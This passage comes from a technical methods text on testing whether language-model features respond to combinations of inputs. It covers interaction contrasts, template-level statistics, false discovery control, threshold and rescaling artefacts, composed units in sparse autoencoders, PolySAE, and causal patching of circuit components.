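To find the lowest amount at which the condition matters, a researcher can plot the simple effect at each amount with a corrected interval and look for the first interval that excludes zero. This is a good way to display the results, but the answer depends on the sample size. If the effect grows gradually, more prompts will lower the amount at which this first happens. A significant effect at amount 5 and a non-significant one at amount 4 don't establish a jump between them, for the reason Gelman and Stern gave. Showing a jump requires a test of the difference between the two simple effects, which has a standard error of 2σ/√n.

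A changepoint model estimates where the effect starts. It assumes that the simple effect is zero below some level c and constant from c upwards. The researcher fits the model for every possible c and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. In the invented grid, the squared error in the simple effects is 0 for a start at amount 5, compared with 0.24 for a start at amount 4 and 0.36 for a start at amount 6. With noisy data, the researcher can repeat the fit on resampled templates and report how often each starting point is selected. An ordinary p-value for the selected split would be too small because the procedure chose that split for its good fit. The estimate is also only as precise as the spacing of the levels, so a start at amount 5 means that the threshold lies between amounts 4 and 5.

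The Johnson-Neyman method treats the amount as a continuous number. It fits a regression in which the effect of the condition changes along a straight line, then solves for the amounts at which the confidence interval around that line excludes zero. This works well when the line is roughly right. For the invented grid, the best line is

effect of the condition = −0.28 + 0.137 × amount

At amount 4, where the true effect is zero, the line gives 0.27. With 20 prompts per cell, the method would place the start of the effect at about 3.2 instead of between 4 and 5. More data moves this estimate further off, towards 2, where the line crosses zero, and eventually the method also indicates that the condition lowers the activation at amount 1. The straight line works better for detecting an interaction than for locating it, because it still captures 69% of the interaction's sum of squares in this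 grid.

Hainmueller and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. They reanalysed 46 interaction effects from 22 articles in leading political science journals, and the effect changed linearly in only about 48% of cases. In roughly 70%, once they dropped the assumption, they could not reject that the effect was the same at typical low and high values of the second input. Some researchers had also reported effects at values where they had little or no data. A straight line is likely to fit features with thresholds poorly, so it is safer to give each level of the second input its own term and fit a curve or a step afterwards.

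The two inputs are usually correlated in natural text, which can also make an interaction test misleading. Simonsohn (2025), in *Dear Political Scientists*, imagines professors who rate PhD applicants by the logarithm of their admissions test score and ignore their research experience. If applicants with more experience tend to have higher scores, a regression with a linear interaction term gives a negative interaction, as if the score mattered less for experienced applicants. This happens because an extra point matters less at high scores, regardless of experience. If score and experience are negatively correlated, the same rating rule produces a positive interaction.

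Matuschek and Kliegl (2017) describe the same problem in large experimental datasets, and the abstract of Simonsohn's *Interacting With Curves* warns that the false-positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations. Simonsohn applies the same criticism to a tool proposed by Hainmueller and colleagues, which estimates the effect separately for low, medium and high values of the second input. *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu* (2025) defends the tool, arguing that the criticism fails once one properly defines the quantity to estimate. Simonsohn answers that their quantity lets the first input change along with the second. When studying a feature, we nearly always want to know whether the second input matters with the first held fixed, so Simonsohn's version is the relevant one here. A balanced grid with a separate term for each level avoids the dispute, because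 its inputs are uncorrelated and it doesn't assume that either effect is linear.

### Templates as the unit of repetition

The calculations so far treat every prompt as an independent observation. Prompts built from the same template are not independent, as Noël's comparison of wordings showed. Suppose there are T templates, each filling every cell with n prompts, and the true interaction varies between templates with standard deviation τ. The standard error of the average interaction contrast is then

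√(τ²/T + 4σ²/(nT))

Adding more prompts per template reduces only the second term. If τ and σ are both 0.3 and there are five templates with 20 prompts per cell in each, the standard error is 0.147. Ignoring the templates would give 0.06. Increasing to 200 prompts per cell lowers the true standard error only to 0.136. Spreading the original number of prompts over 20 templates, with five per cell in each, lowers it to 0.09.

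The simplest valid analysis is to calculate one contrast for each template and apply a one-sample t-test to the T contrasts. The number of templates needed depends on the ratio of the contrasts' standard deviation to their mean. Ten templates give 80% power if the two are equal, but 34 are needed if the standard deviation is twice the mean. A pilot with a few templates can give a rough estimate of this ratio.

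A mixed model serves the same purpose when some templates have more prompts than others. Each template gets its own baseline, effects of the two inputs and interaction, which are assumed to vary around common averages. Leaving out the template-specific interaction is a serious mistake, because the model then treats every prompt as independent evidence about the interaction, and the standard error comes out close to the 0.06 above.

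Activations from a sparse dictionary are mostly zeros, with occasional large values, so methods that assume bell-shaped noise can mislead in small samples. A bootstrap over templates avoids that assumption. The researcher draws T templates at random with replacement, keeps all the prompts of each template together, recalculates the average contrast, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. With few templates, this interval tends to be too narrow.

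Another option is a permutation test that randomly flips the sign of each template's contrast. If there is no interaction and the contrasts are symmetric around zero, every pattern of signs is equally likely, and the p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five templates have 32 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is too large for significance at the 5% level. With ten templates, the p-value can be as small as 0.002. Shuffling the prompts freely between cells is wrong because it simulates a feature that ignores both inputs, so a main effect could distort the result.

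### Testing many features

Dictionaries contain thousands or millions of features. Testing each of the 7,500 secondary features in Claflin's study for an interaction at the 5% level would produce about 375 false positives if no feature had an interaction. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0000067. A sign-flipping test on a single feature needs at least 19 templates to reach that threshold, however strong the interaction is.

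It is often more practical to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features that a researcher reports. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p(i) ≤ (i / M) × q

where i is its position in the list and q is the acceptable rate. All features up to that position pass. If q is 10% and 60 of the 7,500 features pass, the cutoff is 0.0008, and about six of the 60 are likely to be false. The standard guarantee covers tests that are independent or positively related. Esarey and Sumner recommend a correction based on the same procedure for several levels of one grid, so a researcher who tests every level of every feature should count all those tests in M.

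Sign flipping can also test all the features together. The researcher flips the signs of whole templates, using the same flips for every feature, and records the largest z in the dictionary each time. A feature passes if its z exceeds 95% of these maxima. This preserves the correlations between features and makes a false positive anywhere in the dictionary unlikely. It also works with as few as ten templates, because the smallest possible p-value no longer has to fall below a threshold divided by 7,500.

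Features that pass any of these screens will look stronger than they are, like Claflin's top-ranked feature, and Gelman's threefold exaggeration shows how large this selection effect can be when power is low. Estimating the interaction again on new templates, with the layer, token position and contrast fixed, gives estimates that are free of the selection effect. If 60 features are retested, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0008, which is less strict than in the first screen. The new templates should differ from the old ones in kind as well as in detail.

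## Whether a joint response comes from the model, a threshold or the feature dictionary

A significant interaction in a feature's activations does not show which step between the prompt and the activation created it. The model may have combined the two inputs, a threshold may have turned two separate effects into a joint response, or training may have given the dictionary a single feature for two inputs that the model represents separately.

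### Thresholds turn sums into conjunctions

Suppose a unit adds two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.

| | Neither | Only b | Only a | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation, a + b − 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation, ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The effects of a and b on the pre-activation are additive, but the activation follows the AND table exactly.

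What this means depends on where the threshold is. If the unit is one of the model's own neurons, later layers receive 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the model has computed a conjunction. If the unit belongs to an SAE, the threshold is part of the researcher's tool, and the model's activations may contain only two separate effects. With a transcoder, either is possible, because its thresholds may or may not correspond to nonlinear steps in the MLP layer it imitates.

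A threshold can also make an input seem to matter only in a narrow range. For example, with six dose levels and alcohol coded as 0 or 1, a unit might be active when the dose level plus 2 × alcohol is at least 5.

| Dose level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without alcohol | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum with alcohol | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Active without alcohol | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
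| Active with alcohol | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Alcohol raises the sum by 2 at every dose but switches the unit on only at levels 3 and 4. A researcher who recorded only whether the unit was active might conclude that alcohol affects the model's computation only at moderate doses.

If we measure the size of the activation instead, the effect of alcohol persists at high doses. With the activation function ReLU(sum − 4), the activations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 without alcohol and 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with it, so alcohol adds 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The effect can disappear again at high doses only if the measure has a maximum as well as a minimum. A ReLU has no maximum, unlike a yes-or-no measure.

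### Which heatmaps one unit can produce

Some heatmaps cannot come from a single threshold applied to a sum. Ameisen and colleagues derive a rule for this, which they call the parallelogram constraint. If the contributions of two numbers to a unit's pre-activation are additive, then for any two values of the first number (a and a′) and any two of the second (b and b′),

pre(a, b) + pre(a′, b′) = pre(a, b′) + pre(a′, b)

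because both sides add up the same contributions. If the unit is active at (a, b) and (a′, b′), the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the unit is also active in one of those cells. On a heatmap, the four cells are the corners of a rectangle. Whenever two opposite corners are active, at least one of the other two must be active as well.

The same argument works for a nonzero threshold t. If both terms on the left exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t, so at least one term on the right exceeds t. The rule therefore also covers the transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used. Its activation function, JumpReLU, sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

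Their example is a feature for "the sum is 5". To respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to either 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The table shows how the rule applies to other patterns.

| Pattern on the heatmap | Possible for one unit with additive inputs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Yes | One input can contribute nothing |
| Block or lattice | Yes | Each condition adds 1 and the threshold lies between 1 and 2 |
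| Whole rows and whole columns (OR) | Yes | Each condition adds 1 and the threshold lies below 1 |
| a + b is at least 95 | Yes | The threshold applies directly to the sum |
| a + b = 95 | No | 40 + 55 and 50 + 45 are active, but 40 + 45 and 50 + 55 are not |
| a + b ends in 5 | No | 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are active, but 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are not |
| Two blocks with no row or column in common | No | A cell from each block forms a rectangle whose other corners are inactive |

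The last three patterns need an earlier step. For example, the rule "a + b ends in 5" covers ten pairs of last digits, each of which forms a lattice. A separate unit can detect each lattice, as the lookup feature for 6 and 9 does, and a later unit can add up their outputs.

The strength of the response allows a stricter test. ReLU and JumpReLU do not change values above the threshold, so if a unit has additive inputs and is active in all four corners, its interaction contrast must be zero. Such a unit could not produce responses of 1, 2, 2 and 4, for example. This test should use matched prompts, one template at a time, because a cell average can be above zero even if the unit was off for most prompts in the cell, and such averages need not be additive.

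The constraint also requires the pre-activation to be additive across the grid. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation for one prompt at a time, but these usually differ among the four prompts of a grid. A violation shows that something combined the inputs earlier, but this could be attention or normalisation rather than a feature for the pair. The constraint also may not hold for SAEs without a fixed threshold. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest activations at each token, so whether one unit stays on depends on how strongly the others respond.

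### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists discussed a more general version of this problem decades ago. Driving 100 km takes 30 minutes less at 50 km/h than at 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes less at 70 km/h than at 60 km/h. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use this example to show that equal steps on one scale can be unequal on another. Two effects that add when measured as speed can therefore interact when measured as time.

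Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which interactions survive such changes. He imagined a memory test after 5 and 20 seconds, with correct answers declining faster in one condition than in the other. The faster decline may not mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the researcher wants to know about the quality of the stored information but measures the probability of a correct answer, and the relation between the two may be curved. Of the four possible relations Loftus drew, two preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

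All four relations are monotonic, so better information always gives a higher probability. A researcher who knows only that the relation is monotonic can rely on an interaction only if it is a crossover, in which one input raises the response at one level of the other input and lowers it at another. Monotonic rescaling can't remove this reversal because it preserves the order of the values. XOR is an example of a crossover. The responses 1, 2, 2 and 4 are not a crossover, and their base-2 logarithms, 0, 1, 1 and 2, are additive.

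Crossovers were rare in the literature that Wagenmakers and colleagues checked. The researchers classified only four of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions reported in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable. They also showed 100 students and faculty members examples of different interactions, and only four people identified the removable one.

The first three values in the AND table are equal and stay equal under any rescaling, so in principle no rescaling can remove the interaction. In practice, a researcher can rarely show that two values are exactly equal, which is why Wagenmakers and colleagues call this type of interaction "borderline nonremovable". For example, responses of 0.001, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.1 look like an AND on a heatmap, but their base-10 logarithms are −3, −2, −2 and −1, which are additive.

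Features from a sparse dictionary often have activations of exactly zero, but these zeros don't resolve the question. A ReLU gives pre-activations of −1 and 0 the same activation, and no rescaling of the activations can separate them. Loftus limits his argument to strictly monotonic functions, which never give two different inputs the same output, and to responses that have not reached a floor or ceiling. An exact AND pattern in a feature's activations can therefore pass his test even when the two inputs' effects simply add in the pre-activations. Recording the pre-activations avoids this problem.

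Crossovers remain good evidence of an interaction even with a ReLU. If bleach raises an additive sum, it does so at every level of ammonia, and a threshold can reduce that effect to zero but cannot reverse it. If a feature rises with bleach at one level of ammonia and falls with it at another, the inputs must have interacted before the threshold was applied.

Larger grids can reveal nonremovable interactions that don't involve a crossover. Loftus describes a condition called double cancellation. Label the rows p, q and r and the columns a, b and c. If the effects are additive on some scale, then

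if rb ≥ qc and qa ≥ pb, then ra ≥ pc

because adding the first two inequalities and cancelling the terms for q and b leaves the third. In one of his examples, the responses increase along every row and every column, yet the condition fails.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Here rb exceeds qc and qa exceeds pb, but ra is smaller than pc, so no monotonic rescaling can make this grid additive. Because all three inequalities are strict, a ReLU applied to an additive sum could not have produced the grid either. Testing the condition requires at least three levels of each factor, so it cannot be tested on a grid of doses with and without alcohol. Noise can cause small violations, and Dunn and Anderson (2024) propose a statistical test for whether a monotonic rescaling can remove an interaction in *The monotonic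 linear model*.

### Choosing what to measure

In a language model, the same grid can be measured on several scales. The table gives three pairs of measurements. In each pair, the first is additive and the second is a nonlinear function of the same internal state.

| Measurement | Neither | Only b | Only a | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
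| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Projection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.89 | −0.52 |

Logits are a model's scores for possible next tokens, before it converts them to probabilities. With only two options, the probability of the first depends on the difference between their logits, which is the value in the table. The curve relating probability to this difference is steepest at a probability of 0.5, so additive effects on logits look superadditive in probability well below that point and subadditive well above it. Differences of 0, 2, 2 and 4 would give a contrast of −0.28 instead of 0.28. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns that interactions can appear or disappear in this way with yes-or-no outcomes and with any scale that has a floor or a ceiling.

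A model either refuses or complies. Suppose the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying is −3 with neither substance, −1 with bleach or ammonia alone and 1 with both. Each substance adds 2, so the effects are additive, but a model that always chooses the likelier option would refuse only when both are present. The AND pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals could therefore come from two separate contributions to a single score. Showing that the model recognises the mixture as dangerous requires evidence from its internal workings.

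A projection measures how far an activation vector extends along a fixed direction, such as the "afraid" vector. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If x11, x10, x01 and x00 are the activation vectors in the four cells and w is the direction, the interaction contrast of the projection is

w · (x11 − x10 − x01 + x00)

Projecting onto the "afraid" vector is linear, so if dose and alcohol interact in the result, an earlier part of the network must have combined them. The same formula applies to a feature's pre-activation because the bias cancels out.

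Cosine similarity lacks this property because it divides the projection by the length of the activation vector, which varies between cells. In the table, each input moves the activation by one unit in the chosen direction, starting from a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. The second step changes the angle less than the first, so the effects seem subadditive. It is safer to use the projection to test for an interaction and to report the cosine separately.

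Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used analogies to test whether activation vectors themselves are additive. For instance, they subtracted the vector for the sequence 3, 1, 0 from the one for 2, 1, 7 and added the one for 3, 5, 0. If each position contributes separately, the result should be the vector for 2, 5, 7. In small networks trained to copy or reverse such sequences, the correct sequence was the closest match 99.2% of the time. In ModernBERT, a larger model that produces vectors for whole sentences, equivalent changes of wording shifted the vector in similar directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.89).

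This is good evidence that much of the structure is additive, but a vector can be the closest match even when the contrast is not zero. With a cosine of 0.89, about a fifth of the squared length of one shift lies outside the direction of the other, which leaves room for an interaction. According to Zhang and McCoy, whether two factors interact depends on which factors they are. In their account, the subject and object of a sentence contribute separate terms that add. A word and its grammatical role are combined by multiplication, so a grid that crosses "actor" or "chef" with subject or object should show an interaction.

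### Addition and multiplication in the barn owl

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty because a nerve cell fires only when its voltage passes a threshold. A barn owl locates a sound horizontally by the difference in arrival time between its ears and vertically by the difference in loudness. Some of its neurons fire only for a particular combination of time and loudness differences. Such a neuron might add the two inputs and fire only when the total is high, or it might multiply them. A heatmap of its firing could show the same isolated spot in both cases.

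José Luis Peña and Masakazu Konishi distinguished these explanations in *Auditory Spatial Receptive Fields Created by Multiplication* (2001). They played sounds covering a grid of time and loudness differences and recorded the voltage inside the neurons, which varies even when a neuron does not fire. If the neurons added their inputs, the right time difference would raise the voltage by the same amount at every loudness difference, leaving a band across the whole heatmap. The voltages fitted the product of one tuning curve for time and another for loudness. The firing fitted the product less well, because further nonlinear steps had sharpened the response.

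A neuron's voltage below the threshold has the same role here as a network's pre-activation. A researcher with the network's weights can calculate the pre-activation for every cell of the grid, which is far easier than placing an electrode inside a neuron.

### How a dictionary creates units for pairs

Even when a threshold does not cause the joint response, a dictionary may contain a unit for a pair that the model represents as two separate features. Till (2024) explains why training can encourage this in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* The sparsity penalty increases with the SAE's total activation. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and both are present with strength 1. Representing them with two units takes a total activation of 2, while one unit that points along the diagonal between them takes √2, or about 1.41.

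The saving can leave other features unrepresented. In Till's example, an SAE has three units for three features, two common and one rare. The SAE may use its third unit for the combination of the common features and never represent the rare one. Till suspects this explains token-in-context features. The model may have one direction for "the" and another for mathematical prose, and the SAE may add a unit for the pair because the two often occur together.

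Larger dictionaries have more capacity for units that respond to combinations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six units, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine units, one for each colour-shape pair, and represent the blue square with a single unit.

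Researchers have reproduced the effect with invented data whose underlying features are known. Each example combined one of two "colours" with one of two "shapes", and a tiny model compressed these four features into two dimensions. It placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on the compressed data mostly learned the diagonals, each of which represents one combination of colour and shape.

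Whether this was a mistake is disputed. Critics pointed out that an SAE receives only points on a plane, and nothing in those points identifies the axes as the true features. In the first dataset, colour and shape were equally strong in every example, so every point lay on a diagonal and the diagonals were the natural description. The experimenters accepted this criticism. In a second dataset, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently.

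The second result is not surprising, because diagonal units need slightly less total activation than separate units for colours and shapes, even though the strengths are independent. If the SAE reproduces every point exactly, the average total in the second dataset is 0.94 for diagonal units and 1.00 for separate units. When a colour or a shape appears alone, however, representing it takes an average activation of 0.50 with its own unit and 0.71 with two diagonal units. Separate units therefore have the lower average total once more than about 22% of examples contain only one feature. A unit for a pair is a reasonable description of data in which the parts rarely appear apart, but it is misleading if the model uses the parts separately.

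### Whether larger dictionaries make this better or worse

Leask and colleagues looked for composed units in SAEs for GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 units. They first moved units from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the copying error. Some units reduced the error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others duplicated information it already had. Several of these closely resembled more than one unit in the smaller SAE, as a unit for "blue square" would resemble the units for "blue" and "square".

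They then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 units in one of the dictionaries. It had to rebuild each direction from a few of its own 2,304 units, and used about four on average. The unit for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into units for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model identified the original unit from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

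This is good evidence that the directions share meaningful parts, but it doesn't show that the original units are artefacts. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% may include information specific to the combination. The sum of those three parts also can't distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists, which a model has to do.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that composed units are mostly a temporary stage. They liken a small dictionary to a vocabulary with a single word for "sidewalk-tree", which is efficient until someone has to describe a tree without a sidewalk. On their theory, a growing dictionary first learns the most common basic features, or "atoms", and any composed units, or "molecules", eventually separate into atoms.

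They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 units had a close match in every larger one. In one model, as predicted, the unit for words beginning with "a" matched such words well in small dictionaries, missed many of them in medium-sized ones and recovered in the largest. In the medium-sized dictionaries, other units responded to some of the words it missed. A unit for words beginning with "ap", for instance, had a direction close to 0.84 times the largest dictionary's direction for "ap" plus 0.34 times its direction for "a".

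The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more units at once. This may explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs had close to 43 active units as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 49,152 units. Peng and colleagues also analysed vectors for whole texts, while Leask and colleagues analysed activations at individual tokens. It is therefore too early to assume that a larger dictionary will separate every composed unit in a language model. Peng and colleagues also note that no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together.

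Changing the training objective is another option. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains the dictionary with a penalty on units that are easy to build from other units. Till proposed penalising directions that are not perpendicular. In one reader's quick trial on a small model, the reconstruction score fell only modestly, from 0.846 to 0.828. A penalty of this kind would also discourage a unit for a pair that the model really combines, so the absence of such a unit from the new dictionary would be weak evidence that the model does not combine the pair.

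### PolySAE

An ordinary SAE rebuilds an activation vector by adding up its features, so the only way it can represent something specific to a pair is to use another unit. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the rebuilding step terms for pairs and triples of features:

rebuilt activation = b + sum of fᵢ × dᵢ + sum of fᵢ × fⱼ × dᵢⱼ + terms for three features

The first two parts are the same as in an ordinary SAE, and dᵢⱼ is an extra direction that contributes only when features i and j are both active. A dictionary of 16,384 features has over 130 million pairs, so PolySAE builds all the pair directions from a small shared set. This adds about 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2 small.

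The main example for PolySAE is "Starbucks". In a passage about beer and espresso, PolySAE represents the name with a feature for "star", a feature for "coffee" and a strong interaction between them. The most relevant feature in the ordinary SAE responds to company names such as Apple and Google. The example doesn't show that the language model builds the concept this way. The name "Starbucks" identifies the company without any mention of coffee, so the model may have memorised it.

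Koromilas and colleagues compared the two designs on four language models with three kinds of sparsity. For each of six text-classification tasks, they picked the feature that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score. PolySAE's scores were about 8 points higher on average, but the gain varied widely. With TopK SAEs, F1 rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 small and only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. These scores show that individual features became more useful, but they don't show that the pair terms are correct.

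The reconstruction error is more relevant to whether the activations contain products of features. If they contained products that an ordinary SAE missed, the pair terms should have reduced the error. PolySAE's error was lower in only three of the 12 comparisons, equal in two and higher in seven. The differences were small, and they provide little evidence that the activations have a large multiplicative component.

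The strength of an interaction between two features was almost unrelated to how often they occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so the pair terms do not just record common pairs. A language model scored 70,000 of the stronger interactions on whether they matched the concept that their two features suggest, and 12% scored above 0.9. In the steering experiment, adding the directions of two features made the intended word more likely in 230 of 324 cases. This is weaker evidence about the pair terms than it looks, because Koromilas and colleagues added only dᵢ + dⱼ and left out the pair direction dᵢⱼ.

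### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct check uses the feature's pre-activations in all four cells. If the effects were additive, the pre-activation with both inputs would be

pre10 + pre01 − pre00

For pre-activations of −1, 0, 0 and 1, this gives 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1, which matches the fourth value. The threshold therefore accounts for the whole joint response. If the fourth value were 3, the threshold would explain an activation of 1, and the other 2 would have to come from an earlier combination of the inputs. This comparison produces a number for each template, and the researcher can test these numbers like any other interaction contrast.

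A TopK SAE needs a slightly different test, because whether a unit stays active also depends on the other units. The researcher can run the SAE on the artificial vector x10 + x01 − x00. If the unit responds as strongly to this vector as to the real one for the pair, the dictionary would create the conjunction even from purely additive activations. A weaker response suggests that the model has added something specific to the pair. The artificial vector may be unlike anything in the SAE's training data, so it helps to check that the SAE reconstructs it well.

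Even if a transcoder feature's pre-activations are additive, its joint response may still come from the model, because the MLP layer that the transcoder imitates may apply its own threshold. To check, the researcher can calculate the interaction contrast of the real layer's output and project it onto the direction that the feature writes to. If the contrast is near zero in the layer's input but clearly positive in its output, the layer itself combined the inputs. If both are near zero, the conjunction probably exists only in the transcoder. Repeating this comparison from layer to layer can show where in the model a combination first appears.

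If a composed unit disappears when the dictionary is retrained with more units, or with more units allowed to be active at once, it was probably a product of the training settings. The dictionary can also be retrained on data in which the two inputs occur separately more often, which should make the unit less useful if it exists only because they usually occur together. A unit that survives all these changes is more likely to reflect the model. However, Peng and colleagues show that common features generally survive, so a unit for a very common pair might survive for the same reason.

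Till suggests checking whether the direction of the unit for "the" in mathematics is roughly a combination of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. If so, the unit adds little to those two directions. If a substantial part of the direction remains, the researcher can project the contrast x11 − x10 − x01 + x00 onto that remainder. A consistent projection across new templates would show that the model's activations contain something specific to the pair. Testing whether later layers use it requires changing the activations, as *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) does by removing features individually and together.

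## Testing combinations by intervening inside the model

A heatmap shows which inputs a feature responds to, but not which earlier parts of the model produce the response or whether any later part uses it. Two features could have identical heatmaps even if one makes the model refuse and the other has no effect on its output. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the model's activations and measure the effect on the output.

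### The causal two-by-two

The four-cell design works for internal components as well as for prompts. The researcher picks two components, A and B, and runs the same prompt four times, recording the output each time: y11 with both kept, y10 with only B removed, y01 with only A removed, and y00 with both removed. Removing a component can mean setting its activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value from another prompt. The output might be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The same formula as before gives the interaction contrast.

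Papers usually report the damage from each removal, which reverses the sign:

damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B = −(interaction contrast)

In the AND table, removing either input lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so the joint drop is smaller than the sum of the two individual drops. In the OR table, the output falls by 1 only when both inputs are removed, so the joint drop is larger than the sum.

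*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour endings above 32. Removing the MLP in layer 1 lowered the model's score on this task by 0.374, removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The joint drop is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so each MLP matters more when the other is missing, which suggests that their functions partly overlap. For layers 0 and 1, the joint drop was 0.286 less than the sum. This would be expected if layer 1 uses the output of layer 0, because removing layer 0 already deprives layer 1 of that input.

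The interaction can be far larger than either single effect. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examined two units in one MLP layer of DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA. Removing one raised the model's loss by 0.022 and removing the other raised it by 0.006, but removing both raised it by about 2.04. An experiment that alters one component at a time, as Claflin's clamping did, can't detect such a pair. The size of the interaction also depends on the strength of the intervention. When the two units were only partly suppressed, the excess of the joint effect over the sum of the single effects fell from 2.01 to 0.05.

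Researchers can also remove only the interaction. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses prompts with three inputs, A, B and C, and splits the activation at the last token into main effects and interactions, much as Shu did for two colours. The researchers subtracted one interaction term at a time and let the model finish. Subtracting the interaction of B with C, or of C with A, barely changed the model's accuracy, but subtracting the interaction of A with B at layer 15, or the three-way interaction at layer 18, changed it drastically. An interaction can therefore be present in the activations but have little effect on the answer.

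### Gates and the direction of patching

Patching experiments use a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted version might replace the second "John" with "Alice", so that no name repeats.

Patching can go in two directions. Corrupting, or noising, starts from the clean run and gives one component its value from the corrupted run. Restoring, or denoising, starts from the corrupted run and gives one component its clean value. If a component counts as "present" when it has its clean value, corrupting A measures y11 − y01 and restoring A measures y10 − y00. The first effect minus the second is the interaction contrast.

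*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a toy model of three gates, each with inputs A and B. Both inputs are 1 when clean, except in the additive gate, where B is 1.5. Both are 0 when corrupted.

| Gate | Neither clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both clean | Corrupting A or B | Restoring A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 or −1 | 0 or 0 |
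| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 0 | +1 or +1 |
| Additive: ReLU(A + B) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 or −1.5 | +1 or +1.5 |

Corrupting one input at a time reveals both inputs of an AND gate, because losing either switches it off. Starting with both corrupted and restoring one at a time reveals neither, because the gate needs both. An OR gate gives the opposite results, because either input alone switches it on. Either method reveals both inputs of an additive gate. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 fit the AND pattern, since it weakened when either digit was suppressed.

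The OR gate also shows how partial suppression can hide an interaction. Halving both inputs leaves their sum at 1 and the output unchanged, but removing both reduces the output to zero. The pair in DNABERT-2 may work similarly.

Chen and colleagues used the gates to explain why automated searches for circuits miss components. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a task, and most searches look for one by corrupting activations. A method called ACDC tests connections one at a time and permanently deletes any that seem unimportant. At an OR gate, it deletes whichever input it tests first, which makes the other essential, so the result depends on the testing order. EAP, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while the others remain intact, misses both inputs.

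This matters more for disabling a behaviour than for reproducing it. Any one active input keeps an OR gate on, so switching it off requires removing every input.

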